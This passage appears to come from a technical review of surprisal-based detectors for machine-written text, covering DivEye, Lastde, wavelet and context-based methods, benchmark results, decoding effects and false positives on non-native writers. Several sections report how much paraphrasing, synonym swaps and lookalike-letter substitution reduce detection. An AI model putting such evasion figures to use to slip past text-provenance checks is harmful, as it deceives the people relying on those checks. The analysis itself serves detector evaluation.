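Δ²ₜ = Δₜ − Δₜ₋₁ = sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂

"The dog chased the cat", with surprisals of 3, 6, 5, 1 and 3 bits, has first differences of 3, −1, −4 and 2, and second differences of −4, −3 and 6. DivEye uses the mean and variance of the first differences, and the variance, entropy and lag-one autocorrelation of the second differences. For the entropy, it sorts the second differences into 20 bins and calculates

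H = −Σ p_b log p_b

where p_b is the share that falls into bin b. The entropy is low when most second differences fall into a few bins.

A trained classifier, XGBoost, then uses the nine numbers to label a text as human or machine-written. It builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Unlike GPT-who's logistic regression, it can learn that human texts lie in a middle range. When Basani and Chen gave DivEye sequences of random tokens, which have extremely high surprisal under GPT-2, it classified nearly all of them as machine-written, even though high surprisal usually indicates a human writer.

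### Essays, MAGE and RAID

Basani and Chen first compared 200 human essays with 200 GPT-4 Turbo essays on similar topics. The machine essays had lower mean surprisal and lower variance, and they differed less from one another. GPT-who's designers found differences in the same direction, and the same caution applies here, because a lower mean often comes with a lower variance.

DivEye's designers then tested it on two large benchmarks, training it on the training portion of each. MAGE is the later name of the InTheWild collection that GPT-who's designers used. RAID has over 6 million texts from about a dozen generators, including many that its creators altered to fool detectors.

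On MAGE's broadest test, which mixes all the subjects and generators, DivEye had an AUROC of 0.88. It correctly classified 83 per cent of the machine texts and 74 per cent of the human texts. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.70, but it had no comparable training. Longformer, a language model fine-tuned to classify these texts, scored 0.99. DivEye scored 0.86 on text from an unseen generator family and 0.97 on an unseen kind of writing.

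On RAID, DivEye's AUROC was 0.984, and it caught 93.6 per cent of machine texts at a 5 per cent false positive rate. After alterations such as misspellings and paraphrasing, it caught 80.5 per cent. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the rate to 67.1 per cent, and replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets lowered it to 61.6 per cent. GPT-2 assigns low probability to ordinary words spelled with lookalike letters.

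DivEye also needs a reasonable amount of text. On MAGE's broadest test, its AUROC was 0.62 when Basani and Chen cut the texts to 10 tokens and 0.88 when they cut them to 256.

DivEye can also be combined with other detectors, with reported accuracy gains of up to 18.7 percentage points. That figure compares DivEye plus a detector called RADAR with RADAR alone. Adding RADAR to DivEye raised accuracy by less than 2 points over DivEye alone. Adding BiScope, which tests how well a language model's predictions match both the next token and the previous one, helped more. It raised DivEye's accuracy from 78 to 84.5 per cent and its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.93.

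### A repeated row of results

The published tables give DivEye identical results on two different MAGE tests, one with texts paraphrased by GPT-3.5 Turbo and one with subjects and generators that were both new to the detector. In each, DivEye correctly classifies 69.75 per cent of human texts and 83.22 per cent of machine texts, with an AUROC of 0.87. Results on two different sets of machine texts are very unlikely to match to the second decimal place, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

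An appendix table gives different AUROCs, 0.870 for paraphrased text and 0.924 for unseen subjects and generators. The repeated figures therefore probably belong to the paraphrasing test. If so, DivEye did better on unseen subjects and generators than the main table indicates. Its 0.87 on paraphrased text would still be a good result, since Longformer's AUROC fell to 0.75 there.

Another table reports that DivEye caught 99.6 per cent of machine texts at a 5 per cent false positive rate on the unseen material. That is too high for either AUROC. A detector that catches 99.6 per cent at that rate catches at least as many at every higher rate, so its AUROC must be at least 0.946 (0.95 × 0.996). The figures for BiScope and Fast-DetectGPT in the same table also fail this check, but the RAID results pass it.

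### Which features measure order?

Basani and Chen say that the features based on differences reveal "rhythmic and non-stationary patterns" in human writing. In a non-stationary series, statistical properties such as the mean or variance change over time. Most of these features measure something simpler, as some algebra shows.

The mean of the first differences is the easiest to work out. When the steps are added up, every value except the first and last cancels:

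[(s₂ − s₁) + (s₃ − s₂) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁)] / (n − 1) = (sₙ − s₁) / (n − 1)

This feature depends only on the surprisal at the two ends of the text and on the text's length. If surprisal is 10 bits at the start and 1 bit at the end, the feature is −0.091 for a text of 100 tokens and −0.045 for a text of 200. It could therefore help the classifier recognise texts of a certain length, or texts that stop in the middle of a sentence instead of at a predictable full stop. Yet when Basani and Chen examined the trained classifier, they found that this feature was among the most influential of the nine.

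The variance of the first differences is about 2V(1 − ρ₁), as with the squared step score. The same method works for second differences, which combine three values with the weights 1, −2 and 1. If the values are uncorrelated, their variances add up after squaring the weights, which gives 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 times the plain variance. With correlation, the result is

variance of second differences ≈ V(6 − 8ρ₁ + 2ρ₂)

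where ρ₂ is the autocorrelation at a shift of two tokens. In a text with no correlation between tokens, then, three of DivEye's features are the same number multiplied by 1, 2 and 6.

The entropy of the second differences also depends on the distribution of surprisal values. Suppose one token is 20 bits above an otherwise flat contour. The second differences around it are 20, −40 and 20, and the rest are zero. If the 20 bins cover the range from −40 to 20, each is 3 bits wide and nearly all the differences fall into one bin. A few extreme tokens can therefore lower the entropy, wherever they occur. If the bins have a fixed width, a wider spread of surprisal will usually raise the entropy.

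Of the nine features, the autocorrelation of the second differences is the best measure of order. Multiplying all surprisal values by a constant doesn't change it. In a long series without any pattern it is close to −2/3, because neighbouring second differences share two of their three tokens, with weights of opposite sign. A value clearly above or below −2/3 means that the order of the surprisal values isn't random, although the cause may only be the drops in surprisal inside split words.

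### What the feature tests show

Basani and Chen report that the second-difference features account for 39.4 per cent of the classifier's decisions, by XGBoost's measure of importance. The distribution features account for 34.2 per cent and the first-difference features for 23.7 per cent. They conclude that how surprisal changes through a text is a stronger signal than how its values are distributed.

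These percentages don't support that conclusion. If all nine features were equally important, the three second-difference features would together have 33.3 per cent of the total importance. More seriously, trees can use any of several nearly identical features, and the importance is assigned to whichever one they use. A tree that splits texts by the variance of their second differences may be using only the spread of the surprisal values.

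A second experiment removed one feature at a time, retrained the classifier on the other eight, and measured how much AUROC fell on MAGE's broadest test.

| Feature removed | Its value in a long text with no order | Loss in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of second differences | depends on the distribution | 0.026 |
| Skewness | unaffected by order | 0.024 |
| Autocorrelation of second differences | −2/3 | 0.015 |
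| Variance | V | 0.012 |
| Variance of first differences | 2V | 0.010 |
| Kurtosis | unaffected by order | 0.009 |
| Mean of first differences | close to 0 | 0.006 |
| Mean | unaffected by order | 0.001 |
| Variance of second differences | 6V | 0.001 |

The 0.015 loss from removing the autocorrelation is the study's best evidence that order helps, but it is small. Skewness, which doesn't depend on order, contributes more. The test also underestimates how much the classifier relies on spread, because when one variance is removed, the other two can largely replace it. Removing all three together would measure their contribution better.

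DivEye's AUROC was 0.82 with only the four distribution features and 0.88 with all nine. Order contributed at most that 0.06 gain in this test, unless it can also provide some of the same information as the first four features. Some of the gain may come from text length, the two end tokens, or the extra detail that the entropy gives about the distribution.

Basani and Chen also tried third and fourth differences, with almost no further gain. That would be expected if the differences mostly measure spread, because when surprisal values are uncorrelated, the variances of the third and fourth differences are 20 and 70 times V.

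Shuffling the contours and retraining the classifier on them would distinguish between these explanations. An AUROC that stayed near 0.88 would mean that DivEye's performance does not depend on order, while a drop to 0.82 would mean that order accounts for the whole gain. The shuffle should leave the first and last values in place, because otherwise the loss of information about the ends of the text could be mistaken for an effect of rhythm.

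### Rare tokens are enough

Human writing could score higher on all three variances simply because people use improbable words more often. Luo and colleagues work this out with a model that divides tokens into two groups. At each position, the "head" contains the most probable tokens, enough to cover, for example, 90 per cent of the probability, and the "tail" contains the rest. If a share γ of a text's tokens comes from the tail, the variance is

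V = (1 − γ)V_head + γV_tail + γ(1 − γ)(μ_tail − μ_head)²

Suppose that head tokens have a mean surprisal of 1.5 bits and a variance of 2, and tail tokens have a mean of 9 bits and a variance of 6. If tail tokens make up 12 per cent of a person's text and 6 per cent of a machine's, the overall variances are 8.4 and 5.4. If the tail tokens are scattered at random, the variances of the first differences are about 16.8 and 10.8, and those of the second differences are about 50.5 and 32.5. All three DivEye features would therefore differ greatly between the texts, even though surprisal follows no sequential pattern in either.

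Luo and colleagues checked the assumption behind this on news, stories and Reddit answers, using GPT-J as the measuring model and Llama 2 13B as the generator. The human texts generally contained more tail tokens than machine texts of the same length, though the gap was smaller for news. As a simplification, they also assume that head tokens have the same mean and variance in human and machine texts, and that the same is true of tail tokens. They don't need to assume anything about where in the text the tail tokens occur.

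### How Lastde works

Lastde needs no trained classifier. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-free LLM-generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences*, a different team from the designers of FourierGPT, divide a text's average log-probability by a measure of how its probabilities fluctuate. Log-probability is surprisal with the sign reversed. The calculation has five steps:

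1. A measuring model, usually GPT-J, gives the log-probability of every token.
2. Lastde makes five versions of this series. The first is the original, and the others are moving averages over two, three, four and five tokens.
3. It slides a three-token window along each version and compares each window with the next one, which starts a token later. The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers.
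4. It sorts these similarities into narrow bins, ten for every token in the text, and calculates their entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is the "diversity entropy" of that version.
5. It takes the standard deviation of the five diversity entropies and divides the average log-probability by it.

A higher score, meaning a negative number closer to zero, points to a machine.

In a flat contour, every window has the same direction as the next, so the cosine is always 1. In the contour 4, 6, 4, 6, the windows (4, 6, 4) and (6, 4, 6) have a cosine of 0.93, while in 2, 8, 2, 8 the cosine is 0.49. Both contours alternate in the same way, so the similarity depends on spread as well as order. Doubling every surprisal value doesn't change the similarity, so it measures spread relative to the mean.

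Diversity entropy measures how varied the changes are, not how large. A low value therefore doesn't always mean little fluctuation, although Xu and colleagues interpret it that way. A perfect alternation between 2 and 8 produces the same cosine at every step, so all the similarities fall into one bin and the entropy is zero, as it is for a flat contour.

Lastde's default score also doesn't measure the property used to motivate the method. In six pairs of example texts, the human text had higher diversity entropy than the machine text at every level of smoothing. But by default, Lastde uses the standard deviation of diversity entropy across smoothing levels, which measures how much the values vary, not how high they are. If all five human values were exactly 0.1 above the corresponding machine values, the two standard deviations would be identical.

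A second version, Lastde++, also generates 100 alternatives to the text by resampling each token from the measuring model's predictions. It then calculates how many standard deviations the original text's score is from the alternatives' average score. Lastde++ adapts this sampling method from Fast-DetectGPT.

### Lastde's results

The main tests used news, stories and Reddit answers, with 150 human texts of each kind. Each human text had at least 150 words, and each machine text began with the same 30 tokens as a human text and was roughly as long. Xu and colleagues left out the medical answers from PubMedQA because most were much shorter and could have made the comparison unfair. Length is therefore less likely to explain the results here than it is for FourierGPT. The table gives AUROCs with GPT-J as the measuring model.

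| Detector | Average over 12 generators | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.713 | 0.797 | 0.860 | 0.984 |
| Lastde | 0.864 | 0.813 | 0.859 | 0.989 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.857 | 0.882 | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Lastde++ | 0.915 | 0.882 | 0.923 | 0.999 |

Eleven of the twelve generators in the first column are open models, and the other is GPT-4 Turbo. Lastde detects text from most of the open models much better than average log-probability does, but it is hardly better for the three commercial models, even though Xu and colleagues adjusted its settings to improve detection on those three. Lastde++ also has no clear advantage over Fast-DetectGPT on them. Diversity entropy is therefore much less useful for detecting text from these commercial models.

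An ablation separated the two parts of the score for three early open models, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT:

| Part of the score | News | Stories | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability only | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Diversity entropy only | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Both (Lastde) | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Diversity entropy clearly adds information that the average doesn't contain, but beating the average doesn't show that order matters, because the average ignores spread too. SpecDetect is a more useful comparison because it depends only on variance and length. In similar tests, its AUROC was 0.13 higher than that of average log-probability, close to Lastde's gain of 0.15. The generators and settings may differ, so this doesn't prove that Lastde mainly measures spread, but it does show that a detector can gain 0.13 without any information about order.

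Xu and colleagues didn't shuffle the log-probabilities before calculating the score. This test would be easy to run because Lastde requires no retraining. Shuffling would leave the average log-probability unchanged, so any fall in AUROC would come from the diversity entropy.

### Wavelets and the second half of a text

Some later detectors look for changes over the length of a text. *AI-Generated Text is Non-Stationary* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents Temporal Discrepancy Tomography (TDT), which uses wavelets. A wavelet is a short wave that fades out at both ends, so it can measure fluctuations in one part of a text, whereas a Fourier wave runs through all of it. TDT starts with a normalised score for how surprising each token is, and compares the series of scores with wavelets of twelve widths. It then adds up the strength of the matches in three bands, from narrow to wide wavelets,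 and a trained classifier uses the three totals.

On text from the RAID benchmark, TDT had an AUROC of 0.855. The best of the similar detectors tested was Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models and had an AUROC of 0.800. On paraphrased texts from another benchmark, HART, TDT scored 0.812 and the best alternative scored 0.712. The other detectors applied a threshold to a single score, so part of TDT's advantage may come from its three features and more flexible classifier.

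Weng and colleagues attribute the improvement to preserving the position of unusual passages. But each of the three totals is a sum over all positions:

band total = √(Σ |W(a, b)|²)

where W(a, b) is the strength of the wavelet with width a at position b. If the same unusual passage came near the end instead of in the middle, the totals would be almost unchanged. How the strength divides among the three bands does depend on order, but all three totals also grow with spread and text length. The study has no shuffle test. It also carries an unusual warning: an AI system called DeepScientist did about 95 per cent of the work, including the experiments and the writing, and the human supervisors say they can't fully rule out misleading conclusions.

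The study's evidence about non-stationarity comes from 100 machine texts and 100 human texts. The augmented Dickey–Fuller test classified 28 per cent of the machine texts and 15 per cent of the human texts as non-stationary. With samples of this size, a gap that large would arise by chance a few times in a hundred. The test counts a series as non-stationary unless there is enough evidence against it, so shorter texts are more likely to receive that label. The difference between the first and second halves of a text was also 73.8 per cent larger on average for machine texts.

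This is the opposite of Basani and Chen's description of human writing as non-stationary and machine writing as uniform. Their features can't show which description is right, because none of them compares one part of a text with another.

*When AI Settles Down* (Sun, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of more than 120,000 texts, helps explain the disagreement. It found that log-probability fluctuates less as machine text goes on, while human writing stays variable throughout. In the second half, machine texts were 24 to 32 per cent less volatile than human ones. If machine text starts almost as variable as human text and then becomes less so, its two halves will differ more than those of human text, as Weng and colleagues found, but it will still be less variable overall, as Basani and Chen found.

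The detector that Sun and colleagues built from this finding uses only the second half of each text. Its two features measure the spread of the changes from one token to the next and the volatility within short stretches. Both could respond to overall variance, so good performance alone wouldn't show that position matters. A fair test would also calculate the features from the first half and from a random half of the shuffled values. If the second half worked best, the decline over time would be adding information beyond overall variance.

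*WaveDetect*, another wavelet detector, starts instead from the hypothesis that the way generators choose tokens smooths the probabilities and makes them more regular and periodic. That would fit the excess of cycles Ou and colleagues found in machine-written news. It is also compatible with a decline in volatility, since a cycle can continue while its swings become smaller.

### More direct evidence on order

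A detector in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) explicitly models the order of surprisal values. It sorts the values into a small number of levels and fits a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each token's level from the level of the previous token. Using the previous two tokens instead reduced uncertainty about the next level, which was about 2.8 bits, by only 0.0045 bits per token in human text and 0.0076 bits in text from GPT-5-chat.

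DivEye's second differences cover three tokens, but if surprisal has almost no memory beyond the previous token, groups of three add almost no information about order beyond what neighbouring pairs provide. Second-difference features might still describe those pairs more fully than the variance of the first differences does. The comparison doesn't measure how much the previous token matters. That would require a baseline model with no memory at all, and the gain over it would have to differ between human and machine text.

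Surprising tokens could also be equally common in human and machine text but arrive at different times. *Modeling the Arrival Time of Information-Bearing Events in Natural Language* (2026) models when new words first appear and when high-surprisal tokens occur. The timing curves for new words differed significantly between human and machine text. The difference was less pronounced for high-surprisal tokens, which offers little support for detectors that rely on the timing of surprise.

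*Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) shuffles the sentences of a text, or the words if there is only one sentence, and has a language model score the result again. This can show how much the text's predictability depends on sentence order. But shuffling the text changes the surprisal values themselves, so it can't show whether a detector such as DivEye or Lastde needs the original values in order.

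## What changes the result: decoding, the measuring model, newer generators and the writer

A detector's accuracy can change greatly even when its formula stays the same. FourierGPT separated four generators' essays from human essays almost perfectly, but did little better than guessing on Claude's essays. Results can depend on how the generator picks its words, which model measures surprisal, how developers trained the generator, and who wrote the human texts. Several studies have varied one of these while keeping the others fixed.

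### Cutting off unlikely words

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate step, called decoding, picks one. Pure sampling picks each token with the probability the model assigns to it. Most other decoding rules favour likely tokens more strongly, which removes peaks from the surprisal contour.

Suppose four words could come next, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Their surprisals are 1, 1.74, 2.74 and 4.32 bits. Under pure sampling, the mean surprisal at this position is 1.65 bits and the variance is about 0.75 squared bits. If the generator may use only the two most likely words, it picks them with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. The mean falls to 1.28 bits and the variance to about 0.13. Dividing the variance by the square of the mean gives 0.28 before the cut and 0.08 after it, so the lower mean doesn't fully explain the lower variance.

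The effect on a whole text is smaller than this, because a text's variance score also includes differences between positions. Some points in a sentence allow many continuations and others only one, and cutting off unlikely words leaves many of those differences in place. The cutoff applies at each position separately, so it can make machine text more even without creating any pattern in the order of the surprisal values.

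Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each position. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total p, so it allows more options where the model is less certain. Temperature sampling raises every probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results. When t is below 1, likely tokens become more likely, but no token's probability falls to zero.

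*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling and compared it with the older decoding rules. GPT-2 Large wrote 5,000 continuations of web pages under each rule, and the same model measured their surprisal. The table shows mean surprisal in bits, calculated from the published perplexities (perplexity is 2 to the power of the mean surprisal).

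| Text | Mean surprisal per token | Texts stuck in a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 4.51 bits | 0.2% |
| Top 640 tokens | 3.79 bits | 0.3% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 3.71 bits | 0.4% |
| Human | 3.63 bits | 0.3% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 3.36 bits | 0.7% |
| Top 40 tokens | 2.78 bits | 0.8% |
| Top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 1.80 bits | 8.9% |
| Always the likeliest token | 0.58 bits | 73.7% |

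Human text has higher surprisal than text from top-40 sampling and lower surprisal than text from pure sampling. A detector that treats low surprisal as the sign of a machine would therefore work on the top-40 text but rate the pure-sampling text as more human than human writing, although the same generator wrote both. Whether machine text has higher or lower surprisal than human text can thus depend on a setting that has nothing to do with what the model has learned.

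Decoding has a similar influence on evenness. Venkatraman, He and Reitter (2023), in *How do decoding algorithms distribute information in dialogue responses?*, had a fine-tuned GPT-2 reply to 7,500 chat histories under a range of decoding settings. Under every setting, high variance scores were more common among human replies than machine replies, the same direction as in the GPT-who results. As p or k increased, the machine replies moved closer to the human ones. Some gap remained even with pure sampling, which excludes no tokens, so decoding can't be the only cause. The rest presumably comes from differences between the model's probabilities and the way people chat.

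People in the study also rated the replies. Among replies with very low or very high average surprisal, those with less even surprisal tended to get better ratings. This is weak evidence, because the groups with the highest surprisal contained only a couple of dozen replies or fewer, but it doesn't support the idea that a generator should aim for evenness in conversation. In machine translation, by contrast, *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) reports a strong relationship between the variance of surprisal and translation quality. It also found that rewarding evenness reduced the loss of quality that occurs when beam search, a search for high-probability sentences, considers too many candidates.

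### A decoding rule based on evenness

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) bases a decoding rule on the psycholinguistic theory. At each position, the rule calculates the entropy, or expected surprisal, of the model's predictions. It ranks the possible tokens by how close their surprisal is to this entropy, keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold τ, and samples from them.

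In the four-word example, the entropy is 1.65 bits. The word with a probability of 0.3 has the surprisal closest to this, at 1.74 bits, followed by the most likely word, at 1 bit. With τ = 0.2, the rule keeps only the word with a probability of 0.3. It excludes the most likely word for being too predictable, which top-k and nucleus sampling never do. With τ = 0.95, it keeps the three most likely words, as nucleus sampling would with p = 0.95.

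Text that follows this rule can have an uneven surprisal contour. If the expected surprisal is 1 bit at one position and 5 bits at the next, a locally typical text will jump from about 1 bit to about 5. In support of the rule, the study shows that the difference between actual and expected surprisal in human text centres on roughly zero. But this is partly a property of the measuring model, because any model with well-calibrated probabilities will have an average difference of zero on the kind of text it has learned to predict, whatever the writer was aiming for.

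Readers rated stories that GPT-2 Large generated with different decoding rules, along with human stories. Stories from locally typical sampling averaged 4.15 and 4.13 for two values of τ, human stories averaged 4.12, and stories from the other decoding rules averaged between 4.09 and 4.13, with standard errors of 0.02. Locally typical sampling produced less repetition than top-k sampling, but about as much as nucleus sampling with p = 0.95.

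### Tuning narrows the choices first

Most of these experiments used base models, which have learned only to predict text, or versions fine-tuned on one kind of text. The chatbots that people use have gone through further training on instructions and human preferences. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured its effect with the branching factor:

B = 2^H

where H is the average entropy per token in bits. A model choosing among B equally likely tokens at every step would have the same entropy.

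In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, tuned models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models, or 1 to 2.3 bits less entropy per token. At the start of an answer, tuning could cut the factor from 12 to 1.2, which is a drop from 3.6 bits to 0.3. With so few plausible tokens to choose from, decoding settings that made a large difference to GPT-2 may have little effect on a tuned chatbot.

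The branching factor also tended to fall as the text went on, in base models as well as tuned ones. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that log-probability fluctuates less in the second half of machine texts. Yang's group found that a base model's branching factor falls quickly when it continues from a short opening in the style of a tuned model, which suggests that part of the effect depends on how an answer begins.

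### The same text under a different model

The branching factor describes the generator's own uncertainty. A detector usually has no access to the generator and measures surprisal with another model. The average surprisal it finds is then

mean surprisal = H + D

where H is the generator's entropy per token and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal that comes from the mismatch between the two models. Tuning lowers H but can raise D, because it moves the generator away from the ordinary web text that most measuring models have learned from. If a tuned generator had an entropy of 1 bit and a mismatch of 3 bits, its text would average 4 bits per token. That is more than the 3.63 bits of human text in Holtzman's test, although the generator itself was rarely in doubt about the next word.

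The choice of measuring model can change the result. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored the same 2,000 human and 2,000 machine texts, from a collection called GEN, with several measuring models. With low average surprisal taken as the sign of a machine, the AUROC was 0.54 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.53 with Llama 2 7B, 0.43 with Falcon 7B and 0.37 with GPT-Neo 2.7B. Under GPT-Neo, the machine texts tended to be more surprising than the human ones.

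*Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, states that GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models assign systematically lower perplexity to machine text, and builds its perplexity detectors on that rule. The GPT-Neo result on GEN shows that the rule doesn't hold for every collection.

A larger reversal appears in *EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) for text from pruned versions of Llama 2, which developers made smaller by removing parts of the model. With the full Llama 2 7B as the measuring model, average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.39 on these texts. With a pruned model closely related to the generators, it had 0.79. For fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, the choice of measuring model made almost no difference (0.86 against 0.85). In the formula, a measuring model that resembles the generator has a small D, so the generator's low entropy is easier to detect.

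### Which model reads most like a person?

The choice of model also matters for studying human readers, since larger models' surprisals can track reading times less well. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models on two sets of reading times. Within these families, the better a model was at predicting text, the worse its surprisal predicted reading times. In particular, larger models underestimated how long people spend on names. A model that has memorised thousands of mentions of a minor politician assigns the name low surprisal, even though most readers don't find it easy.

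The amount of training seems to matter more than model size alone. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) varied both and found that most models of current size fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training. After that, the models' predictions moved away from those of human readers. The Pythia models used in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* were trained on 300 billion tokens.

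That study's proposed explanation is that reading times mainly reflect how common a word is and how well it follows the word or two before it. In eye-tracking data from 470 people reading 55 short passages, surprisal based on a word's frequency, or on the preceding word alone, correlated with reading times better than surprisal based on two to four preceding words. The Pythia models fit reading times best at about the point in training when their predictions were most like those of such simple models.

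The proposed explanation is that readers may have to move on before fitting the previous word into everything that came before it. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and part of that time goes to preparing the next eye movement. Brain responses linked to retrieving a word's meaning appear 300 to 500 milliseconds after the person sees it. The frequency result calls for some caution because it rests on plain correlations, and rare words also tend to be long.

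This complicates tests of UID over whole documents, because they need a model that uses far more of the earlier text than a person may use when reading at normal speed. Most of the evidence that human and machine text differ in how evenly surprisal is spread comes from GPT-2 and similar models, so the difference could be smaller or larger for a human reader.

### Successive versions of the same generator

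EvoBench covers five kinds of text and 29 generator versions from seven families, with 150 human and 150 machine texts for each combination. The table gives the average AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT.

| Earlier version | Later version | AUROC, earlier | AUROC, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.85 | 0.76 |
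| GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-4o (latest tested) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-4 (April 2024) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that within a model family, more advanced models are harder to detect. That holds for the later Claude and GPT-4o versions but not for Qwen. The changes for GPT-4 and Llama are too small to mean much, since with 150 texts on each side, an AUROC for one kind of text has a standard error of about 0.03.

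The results also varied widely by kind of text, which the averages don't show. On text from Claude 3.5 Haiku, Fast-DetectGPT still had an AUROC of 0.92 for stories, but only 0.46 for peer reviews and 0.39 for social media posts. Guessing would give 0.5, so on the posts the detector tended to score human writing as more machine-like than Claude's.

Detection by average log-probability changed less than detection by Fast-DetectGPT in most of these families. Yu's group gives each detector a score roughly equal to its average change in AUROC over later versions, in hundredths. For average log-probability, the score was −0.9 for GPT-4o, about zero for GPT-4, −3.8 for Claude Sonnet and +0.4 for Llama 3. The benchmark doesn't report variance scores or any measure of order, so it can't show directly whether human and machine text have become more alike in how even their surprisal is.

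How well average log-probability detects a generator's text appears to depend at least as much on the generator's training as on its age or ability. For one set of stories, *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, reports an AUROC of 0.85 for ChatGPT and 0.73 for the newer GPT-4o. The AUROC was 0.57 for Qwen2 7B, a much smaller model, and 0.88 for a DeepSeek model of the same size as Qwen2 7B.

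### A difference that changes sign

The clearest example comes from Tang and colleagues' tests on GEN, which includes text from eight generators. Two of these, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, are open models that OpenAI released together. With Falcon 7B as the measuring model, average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.78 on text from the larger model and 0.03 on text from the smaller one.

Text from the smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, was more surprising than human text in about 97 of every 100 random pairs. Surprisal therefore separates the two groups almost perfectly, but in the opposite direction to the one the detector is designed for. The reversal also occurs with other generators. Five of the seven existing detectors in the comparison had AUROCs below 0.5 on the same five generators and above 0.5 on the other three.

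A detector can avoid some of this by asking how much the earlier text helps. Tang's own detector, Context Perturbation Discrepancy (CPD), measures each token's surprisal twice with the same model, once with all the earlier text and once with only the preceding token:

gain = surprisal given the preceding token − surprisal given all earlier text

It then subtracts the expected gain at that position under the measuring model, adds up the differences over the text, and divides the total by its expected standard deviation under the same model. For example, a token with a surprisal of 6 bits after one word of context and 2 bits in full context has a gain of 4 bits. If the expected gain is 3 bits, the token adds 1 to the total. Totals tend to be higher for machine text.

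On unedited texts from three benchmarks, CPD had AUROCs of 0.94, 0.92 and 0.98, compared with 0.47, 0.69 and 0.91 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.69, 0.68 and 0.94 for Lastde++. But at a 5 per cent false positive rate, CPD detected only 37 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's texts, and its AUROC on GEN fell from 0.94 to 0.80 with an instruction-tuned version of Falcon as the measuring model.

Shuffling the tokens' contributions after they are calculated wouldn't change CPD's total, so the detector's accuracy doesn't come from rhythm or from changes between consecutive surprisal values. Word order matters only because it determines each token's context.

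*Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) presents a trained detector that also combines token probabilities under contexts of different lengths. On text from Claude 3.5 Haiku, average likelihood scored AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.73 across five set-ups, while the trained detector scored from 0.98 to 0.996. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ranges were 0.54 to 0.70 and 0.98 to 0.99. Text from these generators can still be distinguished from human writing, even though average surprisal has become a poor way to do it.

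These surprisal tests don't show whether surprisal in text from the leading models of late 2026 is more or less even than in human writing, or has more regular cycles. The newest generators they name date from 2025. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) included a newer one, Claude Opus 4.7, and found its texts the hardest to classify, with an average accuracy of 73 per cent, against 80 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. But the detectors in that study were language models that judged the texts directly, so its accuracy figures don't measure surprisal.

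### Second-language writers

The result also depends on who the human writer is. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of these essays as machine-written, compared with 5 per cent of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

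The two groups of essays differed in topic and in the writers' ages as well as in their first language. To test whether vocabulary explained the difference in false positive rates, Liang's group asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The false positive rate fell from 61 to 12 per cent, and average surprisal rose. When ChatGPT simplified the word choices in the American essays, the rate rose from 5 to 57 per cent and surprisal fell. People with a smaller vocabulary use more common words, which made these detectors more likely to classify their writing as machine-written.

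The sample was small, the TOEFL essays came from a single Chinese forum, and most of the detectors used GPT-2, so the 61 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to today's detectors. Liang's group also tested average surprisal rather than its evenness. But texts with lower average surprisal usually have lower variance too, so detectors such as GPT-who and DivEye could also be biased against second-language writers. Their designers would need to report false positive rates for these writers to rule that out.

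### Unfamiliar and formulaic writing

Human-written templates, legal notices and research abstracts can cause the same problem, because they reuse stock phrases, which lowers their surprisal. GPT-who flagged about 18 per cent of human research abstracts as machine-written. *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* (2024) criticises existing benchmarks because, for a new kind of writing, they report at best how many machine texts a detector catches but leave out the false positive rate.

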